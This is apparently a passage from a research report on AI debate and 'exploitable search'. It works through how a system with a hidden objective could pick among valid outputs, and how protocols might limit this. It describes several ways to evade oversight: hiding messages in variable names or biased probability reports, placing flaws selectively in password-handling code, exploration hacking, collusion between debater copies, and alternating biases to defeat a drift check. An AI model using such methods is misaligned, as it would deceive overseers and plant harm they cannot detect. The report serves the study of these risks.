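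This calculation applies to the crudest way of dividing the claim. Sometimes a short argument is available. For example, if the prefix already contains a syntax error that no ending can repair, Alice only needs to point to it. If Bob knows a valid ending, he can show it to the judge without sampling. But when neither debater knows a valid ending or has a short argument that none exists, the judge cannot rely on the verdict, even though the debaters may have easily produced a valid program by another route.

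Irving and colleagues described a similar problem in 2018 for simulations that contain random events. Suppose the judge wants a typical year of weekly prices, and each week the price is equally likely to rise or fall. A dishonest Alice presents a year with 40 rises in 52 weeks. Bob cannot object to any single week, since a rise always had an even chance, but a year with at least 40 rises should occur only about once in 16,000 attempts. In this case Bob could count the rises and show that the total is implausible, but Irving and colleagues doubt that a measure that exposes the deception exists in general.

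In theory, they solve this by including the random numbers in the question, so that each simulation has exactly one correct result and the PSPACE theorem applies again. They add that practical systems probably could not learn the resulting protocol, especially if the simulated process is chaotic. As with the prefix questions, requiring a unique answer restores the guarantee but may demand more than a limited honest debater can do. They also consider letting Bob present a second plausible simulation that points to a different conclusion. This might expose a misleading sample, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a reasonable one.

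### What competition between rival answers secures

So far Alice has supplied the output and Bob has criticised it, but Bob can also offer his own, as his second simulation illustrates. In the original proposal, both systems offer an answer, as in the holiday example. Irving and colleagues meant this to work for long outputs too. Asked for a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing (large purchases of bonds by a central bank), each debater would write a complete summary and then show the judge short passages from either one. If Bob's summary would have harmful consequences, Alice could warn the judge before the judge had read most of it.

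Under these rules a valid answer can lose to a better one. In the earlier example of sorting job applicants, suppose Alice submits a program that lists tied applicants alphabetically, and Bob submits one that lists them in the order they applied. The written specification allows both. Bob points out that Alice's program will always put an applicant called Abbott ahead of an equally qualified applicant called Young. If the judge agrees that this is unfair, Bob wins, and in future Alice will do better by submitting a program like his.

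If the judge compares answers consistently, optimal play limits both debaters to the valid answers that no rival answer can beat before this judge, a smaller set than V(x). A system with a hidden objective can then no longer choose an answer with a defect that an opponent could find and explain. This is a substantial improvement on a pass/fail check, and for many ordinary tasks it would remove most of the harmful options. It is also the main reason that debate does not necessarily fail on search tasks, even though proving an answer valid does not determine which valid answer is given.

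The improvement depends on what the judge can recognise and what the rival submits. A comment on *Unexploitable search* argued that if a person could recognise a flaw once someone pointed it out, debate would turn the problem into exploration hacking, in which a system withholds good answers during training so that training never reinforces them. The comment added that the judge must still reward pointing out real flaws more than inventing false ones after the systems have learned to avoid anything that looks suspicious.

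Exploration hacking is a particular concern if the two debaters are copies of one network, which Irving and colleagues suggest as a way to keep them evenly matched. A system that leaves out an important experiment when it speaks as Alice may also leave it out when it speaks as Bob. Under the zero-sum reward, Bob would win by mentioning the experiment, but training can strengthen that behaviour only if he tries it at least occasionally.

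### Why ties remain

Even with an excellent judge and an opponent who makes a full effort, several answers may be unbeatable. Some differences between answers do not matter to the judge, such as the names of variables in a program. If the debaters submit programs that differ only in their variable names, each can expect to win half the time. Neither gains or loses by switching to another program of the same quality, so every such program is optimal.

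Other answers are hard to rank because they are good in different ways. Irving and colleagues allow for this in their holiday example, where Alice may argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare with confidence. To defeat her, Bob must name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets in the judge's mind. If he can't, the judge should accept that the question has no clear answer. This is honest, and probably better than forcing a ranking, but the traveller still has to choose a destination. Similarly, when a research group has to choose between two promising experiments, the system's recommendation determines which one it runs.

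Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a general model that can represent such cases. The debaters see the state of the world, choose their answers at the same time, and then argue. The judge adopts the answer of the debater with the higher score and breaks ties at random. A function τ measures how far each answer deviates from the truth. They suggest that for many questions τ can be set to 0 for all correct answers and 1 for the rest. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play leads only to answers with τ = 0. By this standard, a debate over programs succeeds completely if it always delivers a valid program, whichever one that is.

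The random tie-break gives limited protection because it chooses between the two answers the debaters submitted, not among all equally good answers. If only Alice has a hidden objective and every debate ends in a tie, the judge adopts her answer in about 150 of 300 consultations. If both debaters pursue the same objective, the judge always adopts an answer that serves it.

After training, a system may no longer face an opposing debater. Irving and colleagues note that systems in use can state their answers without running the debate. Training will have taught them to give answers that would survive one. If several answers would survive, which one a system gives depends on whatever habit it has acquired.

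Irving and colleagues also argue in the 2018 paper that using information from earlier debates does not change optimal play, because each debate is zero-sum and the players can do no better than treat it as a separate game. This holds if the players care only about the debate reward. But two copies of a system can share a hidden objective. Neither loses any reward by choosing among tied answers, so they can serve that objective over many debates while playing each one optimally.

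### Answers that differ in degree

Many tasks have answers that are better or worse by degrees, such as estimates of a cost or a probability. One estimate is nearly always closer to the truth than another, so competition might be expected to leave no ties. Kovařík and Carey examined this case in a simplified model called feature debate. The question has a single true answer between 0 and 1, which depends on many features of the world. Each debater names a number, and the two then take turns truthfully revealing features. After a fixed number of turns, the judge estimates the answer from the revealed features. Each debater's score is the opponent's distance from the judge's estimate minus the debater's own.

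The judge's final estimate can depend on who speaks last. Suppose it ends at 0.4 when the debater arguing for a lower number has the last word, and at 0.7 when the debater arguing for a higher number does. Kovařík and Carey prove that if the speaking order is random, every answer between 0.4 and 0.7 is optimal in expectation.

Suppose Alice answers 0.45 and Bob answers 0.65. If Alice speaks last, the estimate is 0.4, which is 0.05 from her answer and 0.25 from Bob's, so she scores the difference, 0.2. If Bob speaks last, the estimate is 0.7 and he scores 0.2 by the same calculation. On average, neither gains anything. If Alice answers 0.3 instead, she scores 0.15 when she speaks last and loses 0.35 when Bob does, for an average loss of 0.1. Competition therefore penalises answers outside the interval but does not favour any answer within it. An adviser who wanted certain kinds of project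 to look expensive could always answer 0.7 and lose nothing on average.

Unlike the ties between equally valid programs, these ties arise because the judge hears too few arguments to identify the one true answer. Allowing more arguments can help. If the answer depends on no more features than each debater may reveal, either debater can reveal them all, and the interval shrinks to the true value. The speaking order also matters. Kovařík and Carey observe in a footnote that if one debater always speaks first, that debater's optimal answers must average to the middle of the interval, which is 0.55 in this example. Constantly slanting answers towards 0.7 would then lose reward, although the debater could still vary individual answers around the average.

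Kovařík and Carey also describe a case in which competition leaves exactly one optimal answer. The debaters argue about how likely a claim is to be true, and each feature is independent evidence for or against it. The order of speaking has no effect because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whenever it appears. Each debater presents the strongest evidence for one side, and the interval narrows to a single number.

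That number can still be wrong. Suppose the odds start out even. One piece of evidence in favour multiplies the odds by 8 and three others each double them, while two pieces of evidence against each divide them by 4. If each debater may present two pieces, the odds are multiplied by 16 and divided by 16, so the only optimal answer is 50%. All the evidence together would give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Neither debater can do better by departing from 50%, so a hidden objective cannot affect which answer is given, but the judge's estimate is inaccurate.

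The result also depends on the form of the question. When the answer is a probability, each relevant piece of evidence supports a higher or lower number, so it helps in choosing between the two debaters' answers. But evidence that a program meets its specification does not help in choosing between that program and another that meets the specification equally well.

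## How much freedom a set of valid answers leaves, and what it can be used for

What a system can do with its choice among valid outputs depends on how many there are and how much they differ in ways the judge does not check. The number of choices follows from the size of the valid set, but only measurement can show how much real outputs differ.

### Hidden objectives and hidden messages

Pfau and Irving define the problem formally in *Unexploitable search*. A reward function R gives each output y on an input x a score R(x, y) between 0 and 1. For a pass/fail specification, R is 1 when y belongs to the valid set V(x) and 0 otherwise. The overseer knows R and uses it to train the system. Inputs follow a probability distribution, and a system A's average reward is the expected value of R(x, A(x)). Finding the best possible output for every input is usually too hard, so they compare A with a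 system A* whose average reward is near the optimum. A performs well enough if its average reward is within a small margin ε of A*'s.

Such a system might also optimize a secret reward function S, its hidden objective. Or it might use its output as an information channel, choosing y so that someone who sees it can recover some extra bits z that are independent of x. The overseer's problem is to design a training game whose approximate equilibria prevent one or both kinds of misuse while keeping the average reward within ε of A*'s.

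The margin ε leaves some further room for misuse. If A* always gives valid outputs and ε is 0.01, a system can give invalid outputs on 1% of inputs and choose freely among valid outputs on the rest.

Developers care mostly about S, but they don't know what it is. The channel is easier to define because its capacity (the number of bits that z can reliably convey through y) does not depend on S. Pfau and Irving suggest that a system without a high-capacity channel would also have difficulty pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose there are 1,024 valid programs and each best serves a different hidden objective. A system that can pursue any of these objectives can send a message by choosing which one to pursue. If its choice cannot depend on z, it produces the same mix of programs whichever objective z specifies. Averaged over the 1,024 objectives, it produces the program that best serves the specified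 objective only 1 time in 1,024.

They call this relation rough, and an average over many objectives can conceal one bad case. A system that always writes the same program with the same security hole sends no message, since its output never varies, but it still helps anyone who wants to exploit that hole. Limiting the channel stops a system from adapting its choices to a purpose, but it may not remove a harmful behavior the system already has.

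### Counting the choices

A choice among N valid outputs can carry at most log₂ N bits. With 1,024 valid programs, that is 10 bits per answer. Over 100 answers it is 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text.

The sender and the receiver need a shared code. If the program leaves ten independent choices between two options, such as ten variables with two sensible names each, one name can stand for 0 and the other for 1. If the choices can't be separated this way, the system can generate valid programs until an agreed scrambling function turns one of them into the message. This takes about 2^b attempts for b bits, or about a thousand for 10 bits and a million for 20. A system with limited computing power may therefore be unable to use all log₂ N bits. It also loses capacity if it avoids programs that would look odd to a reader.

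Even so, the number of usable bits can be large. Pfau and Irving think practical tasks might leave thousands of free bits or more, and mention variations in whitespace, comments and variable names across hundreds of lines of code. These choices are mostly independent, so a system could set them directly without trial and error.

Serving a hidden objective can require much less freedom than sending a long message. Suppose 1% of the valid programs for each task share a subtle flaw that R does not measure. A system indifferent to the flaw produces a flawed program 1% of the time. Over 100 tasks, it produces one on average and has about a 37% chance of producing none. A hostile system produces 100 flawed programs, but both systems have a measured correctness of 100%.

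If there are 1,024 valid programs per task, about ten have the flaw. If the hostile system chooses only from those ten, it uses up about 6.6 of its 10 bits of choice and can still send a message with the remaining 3.3.

An overseer who later learned about the flaw could count how often it occurs, and a rate of 100% would be obvious. But a more cautious system could keep the rate at 1% and choose which programs contain the flaw. In 10,000 programs, an indifferent system would scatter about 100 flaws at random, while a hostile one could put the same number in programs that handle passwords. The overseer could not use the correctness tests or the total number of flaws to tell the two systems apart.

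### A search whose every answer is correct

A correct answer can reveal information even when the system has no hidden purpose. Holland and colleagues give an example in an appendix to their work on disclosure through debate transcripts. Some entries in an array (a numbered list) are marked, and the task is to return the position of any marked entry.

Suppose the array has 1,000 entries, 40 of them marked, and a hidden bit Q determines which half has more marks. If Q is 0, the left half has 30 and the right half has 10. If Q is 1, the numbers are reversed. An algorithm looks at random positions until it finds a marked entry, then returns that position. Its answer is always correct. The search takes 25 looks on average for either value of Q, so its length doesn't reveal Q.

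The algorithm is equally likely to return any of the 40 marked entries, so its answer comes from the right half with probability 1/4 if Q is 0 and 3/4 if Q is 1. If Q is a fair coin flip, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Seeing which half the answer came from reduces this to about 0.81 bits on average, so the answer conveys about 0.19 bits. An observer who guesses Q from this is right 75% of the time instead of 50%. Taking the majority result of nine independent searches of the same array would raise this to about 95%.

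Holland and colleagues then consider an algorithm that knows Q and uses it to choose which half to favour. If it looks in the fuller half 75% of the time, its answer comes from that half 90% of the time and conveys about 0.53 bits of information about Q. If it looks only in the fuller half, a single answer reveals Q with certainty, and the search takes about 17 looks on average instead of 25.

Because both halves contain marked entries, the algorithm could also convey a bit unrelated to the array by returning a marked entry from the left half for 0 or from the right half for 1. A debate about whether the returned entry is marked would confirm either answer.

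### Why a low error rate does not limit the harm

An overseer might tolerate this freedom if no single output could do much damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) develops an argument for this low-stakes setting. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and delivers something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

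The argument has four steps:

1. Debate training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, at most a small fraction ε′ of the system's outputs are incorrect.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. A system with an error rate of at most ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that present techniques can establish all of these steps. The last step requires the number of bad actions in a session to be well below Z, the smallest number that could cause an unacceptable outcome, such as successful sabotage of the research. If the agent takes n actions with an error rate of ε, about εn of them would be bad. With 1,000 actions, an error rate of 1% and Z = 50, the agent would take about 10 bad actions, well short of the 50 needed to cause such an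 outcome. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that every error does as much damage as it can.

They also sketch a version that measures lost value. Let ρ be the most value that any single decision can lose, k the delay before retraining, and T the total number of decisions. The total loss relative to an aligned system is then at most of the order of ρk√T + ρε′T. If the training objective were perfect, only ρk√T would remain. This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision would shrink towards zero.

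Both versions count errors, which in this safety case are incorrect outputs. Suppose the worst single action destroys 1 unit of value and a total loss of 50 units would be unacceptable. Over 1,000 actions, a 1% error rate limits the loss from errors to about 10 units. But if the agent never makes an error and always chooses a valid output that destroys 0.1 units more than a harmless one would, the total loss is 100 units, twice the unacceptable amount.

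The argument would work if the training objective included these small harms, because continued training would then reduce them. Otherwise the overseer has to limit the harm from all 1,000 outputs, not just the 10 incorrect ones. In this example, each valid output could do no more than 0.05 units of harm. That may be achievable for some tasks, but a low error rate does not help show that it is.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. They propose debating the agent's individual actions as well. For errors that are "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful", they expect that other methods may be needed, and refer to their work on unexploitable search. They also expect the regular resets to help by giving the agent fewer opportunities to coordinate its outputs over time.

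The resets should hinder plans that depend on memory. But the next session starts with the same system, which will have the same preferences among valid outputs. Separate runs might therefore coordinate without communicating, which Buhl and colleagues list as a possible objection to their own argument. The finished papers also leave the datacentre, and if a later run reads one, the choices in it could carry a message to that run.

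The problem also arises in high-stakes settings, but Pfau and Irving expect that a guarantee strong enough to rule out every vulnerability there would probably deal with exploitable search too.

### Working code with security flaws

Studies of AI-written code show how much programs can differ even when they pass the same tests. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) compared 32 language models on 119 short programming tasks in five languages. Each prompt described what a function should do and did not ask for secure code. Each model attempted every task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. The researchers ran a set of functional tests on each program and, separately, gave it an input crafted to trigger a particular security weakness.

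Among the newest flagship models, the share of all programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs passed the functional tests, about 30% of its working programs were insecure. One very common flaw was writing messages to a log file without removing line breaks, which works for ordinary messages but lets an attacker forge log entries.

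The same models can often write a secure version. Santos de Moura and colleagues also calculated the share of tasks for which 50 attempts would include a working program but no secure one, and it was smaller than the single-attempt gap in every model family. For many tasks, then, both secure and insecure programs pass the functional tests, and a user who asks once may get either.

The proportions vary with the model and the programming environment. OpenAI's newest flagship has a gap more than 17 percentage points narrower than GPT-4o's, while Google's shows no significant improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro on single attempts. In tasks that involved checking a signed token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python programs. The Python library will not decode a token unless the programmer specifies the algorithm, and most of the insecure programs in other languages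 did not specify it. The Python library's requirement removed the harmful option without anyone having to inspect the finished program.

Larger tasks can produce much worse results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built 186 tasks from open-source projects in which human programmers had once written an insecure version of a feature and later repaired it. AI agents had to write the same features. The most successful combination, the SWE-agent framework with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57% of tasks but produced a working and secure solution on only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

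One of them was a password check for Django, a framework for building websites. The secure version performs a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every check takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. Its verdicts were correct, but an attacker could tell from the response times which usernames exist. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid only raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure from 11.8% to 15.1%.

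These agents used models from 2025, and Zhao and colleagues chose features that people had already got wrong, so the rate in ordinary programming is probably lower. Still, other studies have found similar problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a benchmark of server applications in which attacks succeeded against around half of the correct programs. It also describes a user study in which participants who had help from an AI assistant produced code with markedly weaker security, yet tended to be more confident in its safety.

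Whether an insecure program counts as valid depends on the specification. If security is an unstated requirement, the program is invalid and the functional tests were incomplete. A debate might catch many of these security flaws, because a critic could name the missing step and the judge could try the attack. The figures therefore measure how much freedom functional tests leave, which is probably more than a good debate would leave.

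These studies also do not show that any model deliberately chose an insecure program. The models behaved more like the indifferent system in the earlier example, except that flaws were much more common than 1%. A hostile system with the same abilities could supply an insecure program for every task where it can write one that passes the functional tests.

### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

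The possibility of hidden messages is harder to test with code, but experiments on subliminal learning offer some evidence. In subliminal learning, one model acquires a trait by training on another model's outputs, even though the outputs seem to have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models, as follows:

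1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

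Any list of three-digit numbers is a valid reply, so a list of ten leaves the teacher almost 100 bits of choice. In one experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, even though the teacher's replies contained no words.

These experiments show that a teacher's choices among acceptable outputs can change another model's behaviour even after a filter has removed all visible signs of the trait. Like the studies of insecure code, they do not show a model deliberately choosing harmful valid outputs. The researchers gave the teacher its preference, and nothing suggests that it chose numbers to pass that preference on.

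Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, investigated how numbers can have this effect. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then generated artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. Training on the artificial lists produced between 40% and 92% of the original effect in Pythia and between 5% and 36% in OLMo, both families of small research models. At least part of the signal therefore lies in how often the teacher picks each number. A judge who examined one list at a time would have no reason to reject any of them.

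The effect is sensitive to the details of training. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In the wolf experiment, removing this prompt during testing reduced the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile artefact of the training method. However, Tang and colleagues obtained it when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA does not seem to be essential.

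Other experiments tested more tasks and traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed through the outputs of eight further kinds of task. The strength varied greatly. In summarisation, a preference for whales appeared in almost 100% of cases, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates) and of a tendency to hack in an environment where the model acts as an agent. It also describes the effect as sensitive to the precise setup.

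### When teacher and student share a base model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. Their theoretical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher, but need not do so for a student with different starting weights.

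Later results partly support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. For example, after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured tigers, the Qwen student named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, down from 8.4%. However, Tang and colleagues did far more training runs, using small models, and found some transfer between different models.

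The table gives their results for training on number lists. A run counts as showing transfer if the student was more likely to name the target animal than every control student was. The last two columns describe the gain over the matched control in those runs only.

| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median gain (percentage points) | Largest gain (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
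| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes of Pythia model | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but in these experiments it made transfer much more common and usually much stronger. The large gains between different Pythia models need some caution, because the strongest cases often followed long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

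The effect has been strongest when the teacher and the student are versions of the same system, which is also the most relevant case for an overseer. This case arises when a developer trains a model on its own earlier outputs after checking only that each one is correct.

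## Free choices within the debate itself

Even a debate about a yes/no claim contains a search task, because the debaters have to produce arguments and many different ones can win. Suppose the claim is that a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can prove the bridge unsafe using only true evidence that also suggests neglect. The verdict is correct, but nobody asked the judge to consider the cause. Holland and colleagues give this example in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* and analyse how far a debater can pursue a second goal like Alice's without losing.

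In this model, each debater has two objectives. The task objective Φ measures what the protocol rewards, here winning the debate. The latent objective Ψ measures some further effect of the exchange, such as progress towards a hidden objective. The debater maximises Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight she puts on the further effect, but considers only strategies whose expected task score stays above a threshold γ. As with equally valid programs, she then chooses between strategies with nearly equal task scores according to Ψ.

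For their theorems, Holland and colleagues choose Ψ to be the amount of information that the judge's view of the debate contains about a hidden bit Q. In the bridge example, Q would record whether the maintenance was neglected. Ψ includes information that the judge doesn't notice, but it doesn't include every kind of influence. If Alice slanted her evidence towards neglect regardless of the truth, her arguments would contain no information about Q, but they could still mislead the judge.

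### How much room an argument leaves

Some protocols leave the prover almost no choice of argument. When every step of the agreed computation has one right result, doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the single correct record of that computation. Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*, study equally strict proofs with one prover, in which at most one answer to each of the verifier's questions gives the prover a realistic chance of success. One known protocol for checking the output of a logic circuit has this property. But the efficient methods behind such proofs do not extend to steps that rest on human judgment.

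Alice gains some freedom if she also devises the plan, since several plans may be defensible. She also gains some when steps involve chance. Because human raters disagree, the right result of a step may be a probability, which the debaters can only estimate. The judge then has to tolerate small errors, and Alice can choose which small errors to make. The theorems of Holland and colleagues concern only this tolerance.

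### The protocol with chance steps

They study the stochastic protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed in 2023. Alice claims that an agreed procedure would answer yes with probability at least 2/3. The debaters build up a record of one run of the procedure, bit by bit, over T rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. Alice reports the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that it depends on.
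2. A separate copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so the result is random if even one of them is honest.
3. They write down a 1 if this number is no larger than Alice's reported probability, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or challenges the report, which ends the debate.

If Bob never challenges, the last bit is the verdict. If he does, the judge draws fresh samples of the disputed step and compares their average with Alice's report. Alice loses if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise she wins. The number d sets the precision of the test and is unrelated to the number of rounds.

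In the earlier example of a literature review on caffeine, Alice might report a probability of 3/4 that a human would find a clear methodological flaw in one study. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks human raters and checks whether about three quarters of them find such a flaw.

The required precision depends on how easily small errors add up. The procedure is K-Lipschitz if shifting the probability of every human answer by at most δ shifts the probability of a final yes by at most Kδ. In the worst case K is on the order of T, for example when a final yes requires all T answers to be yes. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and the judge needs on the order of K² samples, so the protocol saves the judge work only if K is well below the square root of T. Under these rules, an honest debater on the correct side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repetition can raise that probability.

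The constants are large. With K = 1, d is 150 and the judge tolerates a gap of up to 1/600, so between 74.83% and 75.17% of the raters in the example would have to agree with Alice. The protocol requires about 20 million samples to measure this. That number does not grow with the length of the procedure, but no panel of human raters could supply it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem by computer with different constants, so these figures indicate only the scale of the constants in the proof.

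### What a small, steady bias does

In the strategy that Holland and colleagues analyse, Alice knows Q, which is either +1 or −1. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if Q is +1 or subtracts it if Q is −1. With Δ = 0.0004, an honest estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.5004 or 0.4996.

Their first theorem covers any Δ below 1/(16d). If Bob is honest and both debaters take enough samples in every round, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the procedure answers yes. Most of that margin allows for errors unrelated to the bias. The bias alone can shift the probability of a yes by at most KΔ, which is less than 1/2,400.

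A much larger bias is risky for Alice. Honest Bob challenges when her report differs from his own estimate by 1/(2d) or more. With a bias of exactly 1/(2d), her chance of winning is at most about 51%, and it falls steeply as the bias grows. This result and the disclosure theorem below also require every honest probability to lie between 0.01 and 0.99.

Under the disclosure theorem, the judge's view contains information about Q at least proportional to min(1, Δ²T) times the initial uncertainty about Q. With K = 1, the bias must stay below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds, up to constants.

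To see the growth in a simple case, suppose every honest probability is 1/2, Q is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and an observer guesses Q from whether the record contains more ones than zeros. The table uses Δ = 1/2,400 and Q = +1.

| Rounds | Expected ones above half | Typical random variation | Chance of guessing Q correctly |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,400 | 1 | 24 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 42 | 158 | 60% |
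| 1,000,000 | 417 | 500 | 80% |
| 5,760,000 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 98% |

The bias adds ones in proportion to the number of rounds, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. In their discussion, Holland and colleagues describe disclosure as growing with ΔT instead of Δ²T, which would mean that disclosure approaches its limit after 2,400 rounds. The first row shows that the theorem is right, since a single extra one is too small to detect against a random variation of 24.

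The bound is cautious. Its explicit constants never guarantee more than half a bit, although the observer in the last row has learned more than 0.8 bits. The limit on the bias may also be too strict, because by the margins in the proof, honest Bob would leave even a bias of 1/600 unchallenged. Δ²T would then reach 1 after 360,000 rounds. Even so, Alice needs hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to convey one bit, whereas a system that chooses among 1,024 valid programs can send ten bits in one answer. An observer could collect those rounds from many debates, such as 5,760 debates of 1,000 rounds each, if Q stayed the same throughout.

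These theorems describe an idealised procedure, and Holland and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. They ran no experiment with language models, so their work does not show whether a trained debater would learn such a bias. The theorems also do not measure Alice's freedom in the bridge example to choose which evidence to present and in what order. That freedom is probably much greater than a tolerance of a fraction of a percentage point, but it is harder to express in a formula.

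### A single report can reveal the hidden bit

The leak is slow partly because the judge in this model sees only the sampled bits unless Bob challenges. If he does, the judge also sees the disputed report, and that one number can reveal Q completely.

Suppose Alice bases each estimate on 1,000 samples. Her honest estimate is then always a whole number of thousandths, such as 0.500. If the judge knows that her bias is 0.0003, a report of 0.5003 means that Q is +1 and a report of 0.4997 means that it is −1. Holland and colleagues prove that this works whenever 2RΔ is not a whole number, where R is the number of samples. By the same reasoning, anyone who reads the reports in a stored transcript could learn Q from one round instead of millions.

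Reporting fewer decimal places would close this route. Holland and colleagues mention lower reporting precision, shorter debates and restricted access to transcripts as possible remedies, and note that the effect of each on correctness needs separate analysis. Rounding would not remove a steady bias, because Alice could still round up slightly more often when Q is +1.

### Checking for drift

Holland and colleagues propose giving Bob another kind of challenge instead of rewarding Alice for reports that match human judgment. They consider such rewards insufficient, since she may gain more from the latent objective than she loses in reward.

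Bob can often detect the bias already. With K = 1 and 5.76 million rounds, the theorem requires each debater to draw about 87 million simulated samples per round. Two honest estimates would then typically differ by less than 0.01 percentage points, so a bias of 0.04 points would be noticeable. But Bob would lose if he challenged it, because the judge tolerates a gap of 0.17 points.

The new rule lets him challenge the last W reports together. The judge samples each of those W steps again and averages the signed differences from Alice's reports. Alice loses if the average is at least 1/(4d√W) in either direction. Honest errors partly cancel in the average but a steady bias does not, so the judge can apply a stricter limit to the average than to a single report.

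Holland and colleagues prove that if a claim is true and Alice's reports are unbiased, she wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If she adds a bias of at least 1/(d√W) and Bob is honest, she wins with probability at most 1/150. The proof for the biased case assumes that no report has to be cut off at 0 or 1.

Alice was previously safe with any bias below 1/(16d), and this guarantee covers part of that range only if the window is longer than 256 rounds. With K = 1, a window of 25,600 rounds catches any steady bias of at least 1/24,000. With a smaller bias, the observer in the table would have at most about a 58% chance of guessing Q after 5.76 million rounds, down from 98%.

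The judge needs about 11 billion samples to audit a window of 256 rounds and about 1.6 trillion for a window of 25,600, compared with 20 million for a challenge to one report. The judge could instead apply a stricter limit to single reports. Given the margins in the proof, catching a bias of 1/2,400 this way would require d to be 11 times larger. The judge would then need only about 2.4 billion samples, but both debaters would have to take 121 times as many samples per round as they do now. Auditing a window leaves their work per round unchanged.

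Alice can also evade the check by changing her pattern. Suppose she adds Δ in odd rounds and subtracts it in even rounds when Q is +1, and does the reverse when Q is −1. Her errors almost cancel in any window, so a drift challenge would fail. An observer who knows the pattern can still recover Q as reliably as before by comparing the ones in odd rounds with those in even rounds. Holland and colleagues claim only that their check limits the strategy they studied, not that it guarantees confidentiality in general.

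The check also works only if Bob is honest. If both debaters pursue the same hidden objective, they do not need biased reports. When the honest probability is 1/2, their copies can agree in advance on "random" numbers that set the next bit to whatever they want, which lets them send up to one bit per round. Taking the random numbers from an outside source, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do in their computer-checked version, would stop this.

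### Why privacy is a different guarantee

A stronger requirement would be zero knowledge, a term from cryptography meaning that the debate reveals nothing except whether the claim is true. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that debate cannot achieve this for every computation that relies on an outside source of answers, such as a human expert or a laboratory.

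Suppose Alice claims to have a secret drug molecule that passes every laboratory test. The judge can confirm a test result only by submitting the molecule to the laboratory, which requires knowing its structure. If neither Bob nor the judge submits it, they cannot tell Alice's real results from invented ones. A debate that reliably rejects false claims must therefore reveal the molecule to them, even when everyone follows the rules. The proof treats test results as independent random bits, so results for related molecules provide no information about Alice's.

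Chiesa and colleagues avoid this obstacle by having the laboratory sign its results cryptographically. Alice can then prove that she holds a molecule with valid signed results without revealing the molecule or the results. This protects her secret, but it would not stop a debater from deliberately disclosing information, because zero knowledge restricts only what an honest prover's messages reveal. A dishonest prover could still hide a message in the random numbers that such proofs require.

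## Whether more yes/no questions about an answer can close the gap

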